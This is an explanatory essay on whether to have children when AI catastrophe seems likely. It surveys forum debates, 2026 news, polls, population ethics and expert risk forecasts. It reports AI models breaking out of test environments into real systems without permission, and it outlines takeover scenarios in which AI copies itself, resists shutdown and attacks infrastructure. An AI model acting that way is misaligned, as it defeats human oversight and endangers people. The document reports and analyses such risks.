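# Whether to have children when AI catastrophe seems likely or near

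## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Some people who think that advanced artificial intelligence may soon kill or disempower humanity have concluded that they should not have children. Others with equally grim forecasts have children anyway. People had similar worries about bringing children into a world threatened by nuclear war, and still have them about climate change. The AI case differs in that the most worried people expect a single event that would kill nearly everyone, possibly before a baby conceived today finishes school.

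For years the argument appeared mostly on internet forums where people discuss AI risk. In 2022 a prospective parent wrote on one of them that they had always wanted children, and had decided to plan for futures without a disaster because only in those would a life plan make any difference. But as the time to start a family approached and AI seemed to be arriving sooner, the thought of having children became distressing. They asked whether their children would suffer when the end came, whether that would be the parent's fault, how anyone could look at a child and not already be in mourning, and whether a happy childhood would mean anything with no future ahead of it.

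### Superintelligence, timelines and p(doom)

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts worry that very powerful AI could lead to disaster in two broad ways: people could use it as a weapon, for instance to make biological weapons, or they could lose control of it. An AI outside human control might copy itself, resist being shut down and attack infrastructure. AI might also help build stronger versions of itself before anyone understood them.

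AI timelines are estimates of when AI will match or far surpass human abilities. A "short" timeline usually means within about ten years, while anyone born now is still a child.

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It is a guess, because nobody has a way to measure it. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher and Nobel laureate, puts the figure at 10% to 20% and has said that any such number is a wild guess.

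Two people with the same p(doom) may also be afraid of different things. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, and others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Nobody can compare that with Hinton's similar range without knowing how much of Amodei's estimate is for extinction.

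These differences matter a lot to a would-be parent. Extinction would end the child's life early, though perhaps quickly. The collapse of civilization could leave the child alive and miserable. If humans permanently lost control, people might live on well or badly, and a few forum writers fear the bad versions more than death. "AI catastrophe" is the general term for extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death caused by AI. Mass unemployment is a different kind of trouble, since a child who never holds a job may still have a very good life. Timing matters too. A 20% chance of extinction spread over a century and a 20% chance within five years are the same p(doom), but it would be odd to plan a family the same way under both.

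### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says "I can't have children because of AI" might be making any of at least three arguments, which have different premises.

The argument from harm to the child goes roughly like this:

- AI may well kill a child born now while the child is still young, or make the child's life terrible.
- To create a person while foreseeing this is to wrong that person.
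- So it would be wrong to have a child now.

The argument doesn't depend on what the parents want or how much they would enjoy family life. One forum commenter who accepted it was an antinatalist, someone who thinks creating new people is always or nearly always wrong. The commenter thought it even worse to create a person one expects to die early. Most people drawn to the argument are not antinatalists and would happily have had children in a safer decade.

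The argument that a child is a bad bet for the parents concerns the parents' own lives:

- Much of the cost of a child comes in the first few years, in sleep, money and attention, and much of the reward comes later.
- If catastrophe arrives within those few years, the parents will have paid the cost and missed most of the reward, and they will have spent the time dreading the loss of someone they could not protect.
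- So people who expect catastrophe soon do better not to have a child, or to wait.

Some forum writers see an advantage in waiting. If AI turns out well, they reason, medicine may let people have children later in life, and in a safer world. The risk is that AI changes little, for good or ill, and a couple who waited are then too old to have children.

Then there is the argument from work:

- Some people can do work that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe.
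- A small child would take time and energy from that work, possibly in the years when it counts most.
- For these people, lowering the chance of catastrophe matters more than having a child now.
- So they should not have one now.

This argument applies to fairly few people, and it doesn't depend on any view about whether a short life is worth having. One commenter thought it perfectly acceptable to create a person who would die at ten or twenty, but was still childless, being busy and unable to afford much childcare.

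The three arguments also depend on different forecasts. The argument from harm to the child depends on what happens over the child's whole life, and on whether death or suffering is more likely. The bad-bet argument depends on what happens in the next several years. The argument from work depends on whether the person can reduce the risk, as well as on how large it is. Someone could think doom 90% likely but see no way to change that, and so have no reason of this kind to stay childless.

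### What people on the forums decided

The replies to the 2022 question showed no simple link between people's outlook on AI and whether they had children. One person had worked for years at organisations whose AI forecasts were among the gloomier ones, and was expecting a baby that year. Another expected short timelines but had two young children, didn't regret it, and would probably have a third. One parent had stopped at one child as timelines shortened, partly because of work on AI risk. A parent of a toddler thought the distress resembled what other people feel about climate change, and suspected that an anxious online community was making itself more anxious.

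The pessimistic parent-to-be forcefully rejected the idea that a short childhood is worthless, but accepted the bad-bet version of the argument. In this version, someone who puts a lot of weight on disaster two years from now has a decent reason not to spend those two years pregnant or with an infant.

A later forum discussion, about having a baby in 2024, began with a milder fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for predicting that superintelligence will kill everyone, had asked on social media for the birth year of the last human who would ever grow up to be employable at intellectual labour, and offered 2016 and 2020 as possible answers. The person who started the discussion also worried about international conflict and extinction. One reply argued that prospective parents have almost nothing to lose, because having children is wonderful if AI goes well, and if everyone dies, it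 makes no difference whether you had them. Others answered that it would make a difference to the parents, who would live with more anguish, and to the child. One commenter compared the risk of unemployability to that of having a child with an intellectual disability, and suggested that anyone who would love such a child had little reason to be put off by machines cleverer than people.

Many of the people who said yes were parents, including one with four children and one expecting a second. Their answers are weak evidence about what most people with short timelines do. Parents have reasons to speak well of a large and irreversible choice they have made, and people who decided against children may not want to discuss it with strangers.

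Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, have mostly argued about how having children affects the parents' work. One argued that the best reason to have children is that it would make the parents happier or more productive, and that anyone who claims having children is a cost-effective way to do good has the burden of proof. Another replied that this may make sense for each individual but still be bad for the movement as a whole.

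The clearest disagreement came in November 2025, after an essayist wrote that they would not get to raise a family because of AI. The essayist put the chance of superintelligence within our lifetimes at about 85% and p(doom) at about two-thirds. An objector replied that it would be honest to say "I don't want to raise a family", because the essayist could very probably raise one if they were willing to try.

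The disagreement was partly about what "having a family" means. The essayist meant raising children from birth to about eighteen, which extinction within nineteen years or so would make impossible. The essayist conceded that if raising a child to the age of one were enough, probably nothing would prevent it, since they put the chance of doom in the next two years at under 20%. A commenter who sided with the essayist gave the example of a couple with a genetic condition who expect any child of theirs to die at three, and who can reasonably say that they "can't have children" even though they can conceive.

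But they disagreed much more about the odds of catastrophe than about words. When pressed, the objector gave very rough odds of 1% for superintelligence within twenty years, and 5% for its killing everyone within a century of its arrival. Together, those imply at most one chance in 2,000 that it kills a baby born now before the age of twenty. The essayist thought the chance was above one in two. With estimates a thousandfold apart, they would not settle whether to have children by agreeing on what a family is. One reader complained that the objector should have made the difference plain in the first comment, and another replied that the objector had.

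### September 2026

The argument reached a much larger public in the autumn of 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and warned that some people who build AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

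Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Two more of the company's safety researchers supported Coxon's account. Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Hubinger's estimate was one person's judgment, but it was more useful to a parent than most earlier ones because he specified both the outcome and the time span.

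Some people took the warning for advertising. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, and saying that its product might end the world also suggested that the product was powerful. In a *Politico* poll that month, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

The warnings also reached parents. In *Parents confront a new fear*, for CNN, Shammas (2026) described how Molly Kinder stopped walking when she read them on her way home from dropping her children at elementary school. Kinder had worked on AI policy and already knew the subject. According to *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the same story, she still reacted as a mother, and she now wants mothers to organise against catastrophic risk. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, had thought for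 a long time about climate change before having a son three and a half years earlier, but she had not considered superintelligent computers. She said the fear is now constantly on her mind.

Kinder and Black already had children, so they are examples of the fear but not of choosing to stay childless because of it. But Kalaycı writes of mothers who, after their children were born, question what it meant to bring them into this world, which is the argument from harm to the child.

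Some of the people building AI have spoken warmly about parenthood. In Business Insider's *AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have kids*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, calls this "a great time to have a kid" and expects to have another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes spending nights reading parenting books. He says he isn't worried about children growing up with AI, even though they will never match its raw intelligence.

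Altman's reassurance about living alongside AI doesn't address the worry of a parent who read Coxon's posts, which is that the child may not survive. A person could consistently take the danger seriously and have children, either because they think a short life is well worth having or because they give more weight to the futures that go well. Executives also have commercial reasons to sound hopeful about the world they are making, so their family plans are weak evidence about the risk.

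### How many people feel this way?

Fear of extinction from AI is now common, though how common depends a good deal on the question asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. The *Politico* poll, which Public First conducted online with 2,064 adults on September 13–15, asked how large the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. Kalaycı writes that 64% of Americans see a serious threat to humanity's existence, which is close to the sum of those three answers, but doesn't name a poll.

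None of these figures is a p(doom) in the sense used on forums. "Moderate" could mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another, and a person may well think that AI will eventually destroy humanity but still expect to have grandchildren before then.

There is also reason to doubt that people who give such answers organise their lives around them. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, before the September alarm, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Yet Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. By Jain's figures, more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off their list. Choosing a political issue is not much like deciding whether to have a baby, and some of them may take the danger more seriously in their family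 decisions than in their politics. Still, neither the 27% nor the 73% measures the share of people whose family plans AI has changed.

Polls that address AI and family life more directly have focused on careers. In a Harris Poll survey for the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, 81% of parents with children between kindergarten and eleventh grade said that AI had changed how they think about their child's future career. Credit Karma's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures* also reports that 89% had already changed how they prepare the child for the future. These parents had their children years ago, so their answers cannot show whether AI puts anyone off having a first child or a second.

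To find that out, a pollster would have to ask adults who do not expect to have children, or more children, for their reasons, and list AI separately from money, health, climate and the lack of a partner. The pollster would also have to ask whether those who chose AI meant extinction or unemployment. Without such numbers, the evidence for the motive is what individuals have said about themselves, and most of them follow AI far more closely than the average prospective parent.

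## Is it wrong to create a child whose life may be short?

The usual reply to the argument from harm to the child is that a happy childhood is good for the child, whatever comes afterwards. Julia Wise gives this reply as a parent in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She thinks AI may make the world a lot darker or a lot brighter, and can't tell which. She still finds it pretty clear that it's better for a reasonably happy person to live and die early than never to exist. She thinks most children are having a good time by the age of one or so, and that even another five, ten or twenty years would therefore be well worth having. When she asked her older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

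Wise admits that there is little good data on how happy children are. She cites a finding that happiness over a lifetime follows a U-shape, with childhood at one of the high ends, but a commenter replied that other analyses don't find this pattern. So the claim that children are happy rests mainly on what parents see. It is believable for children in safe and loving homes, but less so for a child whose parents are always in visible dread.

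Parents who answered the worried parent-to-be of 2022 mostly said that a child's happiness can have meaning without a future. One remembered a childhood full of books and games, with no thought of the future. Another commenter pointed out that everyone's life is finite, and asked whether that makes all our lives meaningless too. These replies seem right about a five-year-old but are weaker for a sixteen-year-old, who makes plans and reads the news. Expecting to die at twenty could spoil much of a teenager's happiness.

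Existing children's views of their own lives are also limited evidence about whether to create a child. David Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, points out that "a life worth living" can mean a life worth continuing or a life worth starting, and that people set a higher bar for starting one. Most people don't think that lacking a limb makes a life worth ending, but many of them think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb. Wise's children were talking about lives they already had. Their gladness is some evidence that those lives are good, but very little evidence about where the bar for starting a life should be.

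An early death can be terrible for a child whose life was well worth starting. Jeff McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, holds that death is bad mainly because it prevents the good things that would have followed. How bad it is depends on how good the lost years would have been, and on how closely memory, character and desires would have connected the one who dies to their later self. These connections are very weak in a newborn, stronger at eighteen months and much stronger at ten years. So a ten-year-old killed by AI suffers a grave misfortune compared with living on, even if those ten years were good. The parents would have strong reason to try to prevent the death, but the death alone would not give them reason to wish that the child had never existed.

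### A worked example

One way to put all this together is to add up how well the child's life might go, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose that

- p is the chance of catastrophe during childhood;
- L is the value, to the child, of a full life;
- S is the value of a short but happy life with a quick end;
- q is the chance that the catastrophe, if it comes, brings great suffering;
- D is how bad such a life would be overall, after counting the happy years before it.

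The expected value of the child's life is then

(1 − p)L + p[(1 − q)S − qD].

The expression in square brackets is the average value of a life in which the catastrophe occurs. If it is positive, and a full life is good, then the total is positive for every value of p, even for someone certain that the catastrophe will happen.

Now put in some invented numbers, counting one good year as one unit. Let L = 80, S = 10, D = 100 and q = 0.2. The bracket comes to 8 − 20 = −12. The total reaches zero when 80(1 − p) = 12p, which happens at a p of about 87%. With the other numbers fixed, changing q gives this:

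| Chance that the end brings great suffering (q) | Value of the bracket | Chance of catastrophe (p) at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | never |
| 20% | −12 | about 87% |
| 50% | −45 | 64% |
| 100% | −100 | about 44% |

Two people who both put p(doom) at 90% would reach opposite answers if one thought there was a 5% chance of great suffering and the other thought there was a 20% chance. How the end comes matters more here than p(doom), because p(doom) alone can never make the answer negative. These numbers can't be used to prove anything about real children, and the actual likelihood of catastrophe needs separate treatment.

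The sum also depends on two assumptions that philosophers dispute. One is that a child's expected happiness counts in favour of creating the child. The other is that a large chance of a good life can make up for a small chance of a terrible one.

### Does happiness count in favour?

Many people accept the procreation asymmetry, which is that expected misery is a reason not to create a person, while expected happiness is no reason to create one. McMahan named the asymmetry in 1981. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009), he still found it compelling but extraordinarily hard to justify. Every life contains some bad things, so if the good things counted for nothing, there would be an objection to having any child, however happy. Defenders of the asymmetry must therefore claim that the good things in a life can cancel the bad ones but are no reason to create that life,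 a distinction McMahan found ad hoc.

If one accepts it anyway, a positive total means only that the parents are permitted to have the child, and gives them no reason to do so. Many prospective parents already see the matter this way.

McMahan's idea that good years can cancel bad ones is harder to apply to risk, because it compares years within one life. With AI, the happiness and the misery may belong to different possible futures. It isn't obvious that the happiness a child would have had if AI had gone well can cancel the misery of a child for whom it went badly. But if it can't, every pregnancy is objectionable, since any child might have a miserable life for reasons unrelated to AI.

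McMahan now prefers a weaker asymmetry: there is some reason to create a happy person, but a much stronger reason not to create an equally unhappy one. He thinks this makes having children generally permissible. In the sum, his view would give suffering extra weight. If D counts threefold, the bracket falls from −12 to −52 and the break-even p falls from 87% to about 61%. McMahan concedes that his view also has awkward consequences, and thinks common intuitions about creating people are too confused for any theory to fit them all.

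### Antinatalism

Benatar, the best-known defender of antinatalism, goes much further and thinks coming into existence is always a harm. He says the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On his view, a person who never exists avoids all the pain and misses nothing, so existence has a disadvantage and no advantage compared with never existing, whatever the amounts of pleasure and pain.

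In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar argues that his asymmetry explains judgments most people share better than its rivals do. For instance, we are sad about suffering in distant places, but we don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Thaddeus Metz, a critic, proposed a simpler principle, that one may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this only restates what needed explaining.

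Even so, the conclusion is very hard to accept, because it implies that a century of bliss with one headache in it would harm the person who lived it. Responding to Christopher Belshaw, another philosopher with antinatalist conclusions, McMahan points out that people sensibly agree to a debilitating operation in order to live longer and enjoy more. If good things can make up for bad ones within a life, he reasonably asks, why can't they when we are deciding whether to start one?

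Benatar's argument also doesn't depend on AI. Its conclusion is the same whether p(doom) is zero or 90%, so people who worry about AI but aren't antinatalists can't use it as a reason not to have children now.

People who think it is wrong to create such a child can argue that starting a life requires meeting a higher bar, while still accepting that most lives clear it. *Wrongful Life* (2004) argues that it is wrong to create someone whose life will predictably be of very poor quality, even if the life is worth living on balance and the parents could not have had a better-off child instead. It isn't clear that a life of ten happy years falls below such a bar, since it is short but not of poor quality while it lasts.

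One antinatalist commenter in the later forum discussion thought humanity has a real chance of something much better than the natural human condition, but that nobody should create a life until we get there. In 2012 the commenter had advised people to wait until we know more about what existence can offer. With superintelligence now expected within five years, there didn't seem to be much longer to wait, though the commenter also thought superintelligence might turn out very badly for humans.

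*Critical Study of Better Never to Have Been* (2009) discusses Benatar's related point that if much better lives than ours were common, we would probably think it wrong to create people with lives like ours. But a child born now might live to enjoy a transformed future, which counts in favour of having the child. Another forum writer thought that less than a hundred years was far too little for a fulfilling life, but conceded that children might be mostly fine with being born for the chance of a very long one.

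### Consent and imposed risk

No child agrees to be born. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin considers this a serious objection to procreation, since parents expose the child to life's harms. She seems unwilling to conclude that having children is always wrong, though others have drawn that conclusion from her argument. Rivka Weinberg, who also thinks procreation imposes a risk on someone else, replies that children can't consent and that we may ask what they would have agreed to. An appeal to consent alone, like Benatar's argument, counts against every birth.

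Weinberg's own account leaves room for AI to make a difference. In *The Risk of a Lifetime*, Weinberg (2015) suggests that we choose rules for procreation without knowing who we will be. We know the odds of various outcomes, and that we will live under the rules twice, first as a child whose parents followed them and later as a would-be parent. Weinberg derives two principles from this. Parents must want to raise, love and nurture the child, and they may impose a risk only if it would not be irrational to accept that risk at one's own birth in exchange for being allowed to have children under the same conditions.

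According to Jensen's review of *The Risk of a Lifetime*, Weinberg thinks the second principle rules out having a child at risk of Tay-Sachs, a disease that kills most affected children within a few years. When both parents carry the gene, each child has a one in four chance of having the disease. A reader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe during childhood at 25% might therefore expect the principle to forbid having children now.

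The cases differ in two ways, though. A child with Tay-Sachs suffers terribly for much of a very short life, while a child who dies in an AI catastrophe may have had ten good years. Carriers can also often avoid the risk by finding a partner who doesn't carry the gene, but choosing a different partner wouldn't protect a child from superintelligence. A rule against taking the AI risk would require a whole generation to give up having children, and anyone choosing rules in Weinberg's way would have to count that loss too. She similarly allows very poor people to have one or two children, though not six, because being a parent is worth so much to them.

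Jensen objects that Weinberg never explains why a 25% risk of a disease is too high, or says whether 5% would be. Applying Weinberg's principle to p(doom) raises the same problem. The principle would presumably forbid having a child who is almost certain to be miserable and allow having one who has a small chance of a quick death, but most worried parents are somewhere in between.

### Who is the victim?

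Suppose a couple have a daughter in 2027, and AI kills her, along with everyone else, in 2037. Could she complain that her parents should have waited, or had no children? If they had waited until 2032, they would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and she would never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser summarises Parfit's claim that a choice doesn't harm someone, in a sense that matters morally, if the person has a life worth living and would not have existed otherwise.

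If Parfit is right, the second premise of the argument from harm to the child is false for every child whose short life is worth living. Even if her parents foresaw that she might die at ten, that isn't enough to show that they wronged her by creating her. If an AI kills her, the people who built it wronged her, since she would have gone on living if they hadn't built it.

Wise's claim that a short life is better than none is also not correct, strictly speaking. McMahan argues that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because never existing would then have to be worse for someone, and there would be no one to be worse off. But a happy life can still be good for the person who has it, and Wise's reply depends only on that.

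Many philosophers doubt that the puzzle makes procreation almost always permissible. In an online question session, *I am Rivka Weinberg, philosopher and author*, Weinberg's short answer to whether it does was "so not!" McMahan gives the example of a woman who will have a child with almost no sense of smell if she conceives now, but a different child with a normal sense of smell if she first takes a medicine for six weeks. Most people think she should take the medicine, although the child she would otherwise have had could not complain. Pummer, considering only suffering, argues in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* that we can have a duty to create people whose lives contain less suffering instead of different people whose lives contain more. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) think that existence itself can rarely count as an injury, so in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*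 they look to what responsible parents would do.

The smell example is persuasive because the woman can have a better-off child by waiting six weeks. A couple worried about AI may be able to wait too, but they don't know whether a later child would be safer. If their only alternative is to have no child, they can't choose a better-off child instead.

### When half of all children died

A forum commenter asked a parent worried about AI in 2022 to imagine living when a child had less than a 50% chance of reaching adulthood, and suggested that the parent would probably still have had children.

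Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) estimates that in most known historical societies, about half of children died before adulthood, and about a quarter died in their first year. In Sweden between 1750 and 1780, 40% died before the age of fifteen. *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013), the source of many of these figures, puts childhood deaths at about 47.5%. Today the figure is about 4% globally and about 0.3% in the safest countries. A 10% chance of extinction during childhood would greatly increase the risk to a child in one of those countries, but that child would still be much more likely to survive childhood than a Swedish child was in 1750.

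If a substantial chance of early death makes it wrong to have a child, nearly every parent in history did wrong, which few people will accept. Still, the fact that people had children doesn't show that they were right to, and they had much less control over it than couples have now. Many of the deaths also came in infancy when, on McMahan's account, the child had least to lose, whereas an AI catastrophe could just as easily come when a child is nine.

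Another commenter objected that smallpox took children one at a time, more or less, while AI would take them all together. Take a family with six children, each with an even chance of surviving. If the deaths are independent, the parents have about a 1.6% chance of losing all six, and the same chance of losing none. They will almost certainly bury some and raise others. If a single catastrophe decides everything, they have a 50% chance of losing all six and a 50% chance of losing none. (Real deaths were never fully independent, since infections spread within families.)

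Each of the six still has a 50% chance of dying, whether or not the deaths are correlated. The correlation matters to parents who want at least one child to survive them, and it matters a great deal to anyone who cares whether humanity has a future. But it does little to show that creating a particular child wrongs that child. It also means that parents who die in the same catastrophe don't spend decades grieving.

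### Outcomes worse than death

The hardest case is a future in which the child lives and suffers. Wise says she assumes in her reply that death is the worst outcome. She says she hasn't properly thought through the ethics of a dystopia or torture scenario and finds it very difficult to think about, and she tells undecided people to think about it more than she has.

A commenter on the essay doubted the assumption. Wise had quoted C. S. Lewis's advice to let the atomic bomb find us doing sensible and human things, and the commenter wondered what survivors of the atomic bombings, and their children, would make of it. Some forum writers expect that an AI that killed everyone would do it quickly, but that is no comfort about AI catastrophes that people would live through.

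Most of the defences above fail here. Under the procreation asymmetry, expected misery is a strong reason not to create someone, and Parfit's puzzle applies only to lives worth living. The remaining defence is the hope that such outcomes are unlikely enough. With the invented numbers, and both p and q at 20%, the total would turn negative only if D exceeded 1,640, which is equal in size to the good of more than twenty full lives. No ordinary childhood illness or war would be nearly that bad, but centuries of suffering might be, and then even a tiny q could outweigh everything else.

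But L has no obvious ceiling either. If AI might keep people miserable for a thousand years, it might also keep them happy for a thousand years, so the sum depends mostly on two extreme possibilities that nobody knows how to estimate. People who think preventing misery matters more than creating happiness will lean towards not having a child. They need to know how much of their p(doom) consists of futures in which people go on living in misery.

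## How much should uncertain forecasts weigh in the decision and its timing?

People often object that an AI catastrophe is far from certain. One effective altruist who wanted a child estimated the risk at 2%. They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% chance this century, which Ord thought could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and divided it by five because broad predictions about the future so often fail. By comparison, a person's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and few couples stay childless for fear of that.

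It's hard to see why the right number is five. A forecast that the coming decades will be fairly normal is also a broad prediction, and it could fail too. One commenter expected the title to introduce a reason not to change one's life even if the risk is high, but found mostly reasons to think the risk is low, so the strength of this reply depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### What experts say about the risk

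In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey included four versions of a question about the chance of outcomes like human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% on three versions and 10% on the fourth. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

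Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the survey, but he refused. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions took the doomers' perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the sample overrepresents worried researchers. Researchers also answer differently when a survey doesn't bring up extinction. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential threat was not the main answer. But someone can worry most about misinformation and still think extinction 5% likely. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reports that more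 than half of the researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop frontier AI development, though people can want that for many reasons.

The best recent numbers come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Extinction can't be more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the median expert's chance of extinction by 2050 is at most 5% even with rapid progress. These estimates don't cover a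 future in which AI takes control and leaves most people alive.

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates. At a meeting of leaders in that field in February 2026, 59 attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with the middle half of answers between 14% and 50% and the full range from 5% to 95%. Selection may have raised these estimates, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose this work, and a critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, and the difference would matter a lot to a prospective parent. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and thought disempowerment might not even be bad.

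Some alarming figures are about much milder events. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. Catastrophes included a loss of over $100 billion, a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy, so nobody can use these figures to work out a child's chance of dying.

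All these numbers are unreliable. The institute that runs the forecasting panel found in 2023 that people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the question asked for the chance as "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower. In the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Nobody can check which forecasters are good at predicting extinction, since it happens at most once.

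### Timelines, and the people who expect the worst

The same panel answered a question about timelines in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every profession, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives very roughly a one in five chance of AGI before a child born in 2027 turns twelve.

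The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will improve. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Forecasters who expect AI sooner have revised their predictions a lot. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small research group called AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved the other way, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is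 a deliberate slowdown. Their main reason was an estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is doing part of the work. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All these revisions came in less than a year, so the forecasts could easily change between the time a couple starts trying for a baby and the birth.

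Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the 2027 milestone a somewhat less than 50% chance and worries that some people now treat it as the default. Mowshowitz adds that people may be forecasting different events, such as when AI takes over AI research, when humans can no longer change the outcome, or when everyone is dead. A parent cares most about the last, which could happen long after the first or never.

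Some people who have worked at leading AI companies think the danger is large and close. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several estimates besides the "more than 10% within a decade" that Evan Hubinger gave in September. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

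They argue, roughly, that AI will soon speed up its own development and that nobody yet knows how to make sure the resulting systems do what people want. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI doubts that any lab has solved this problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). By November, Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months, Mowshowitz reports.

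These people know the technology well, and the panel finished its surveys before the summer's escapes from test environments, so it would be a mistake to lose their views in an average. Still, much of the disagreement is about what happens after very capable AI arrives, which nobody has experienced. Takeover also needn't kill everyone. One safety researcher who puts takeover within ten years at about 35% mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that around half of the people then alive would die as a result. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance that a given person dies, though some of the deaths might come after the ten years.

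### From a forecast to a child's chances

The simplest way to turn a forecast into a child's prospects is to assume a constant annual hazard, meaning that each year the catastrophe has the same probability h of happening if it has not happened before. If the total risk over T years is P, then (1 − h)^T = 1 − P, and a child born today has a (1 − h)^a chance of reaching age a without the catastrophe.

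| Total risk | Annual hazard | Chance of reaching 5 without catastrophe | Chance of reaching 18 without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over 24 years | 0.2% | 99% | 96% |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.0% | 95% | 83% |
| 20% over 20 years | 1.1% | 95% | 82% |
| 70% over 10 years | 11% | 55% | 11% |
| 70% over 3 years | 33% | 13% | under 0.1% |

The first row is roughly the panel's median for rapid progress, and most people would survive the event it describes. The second is the bottom of Hubinger's range, and the last is Williams's estimate. The essayist who wrote in 2025 that they would not get to raise a family put their chance of raising children to adulthood at about 15%, close to the fourth row. The objector replied that a 15% chance is not hopeless for someone who really wants children.

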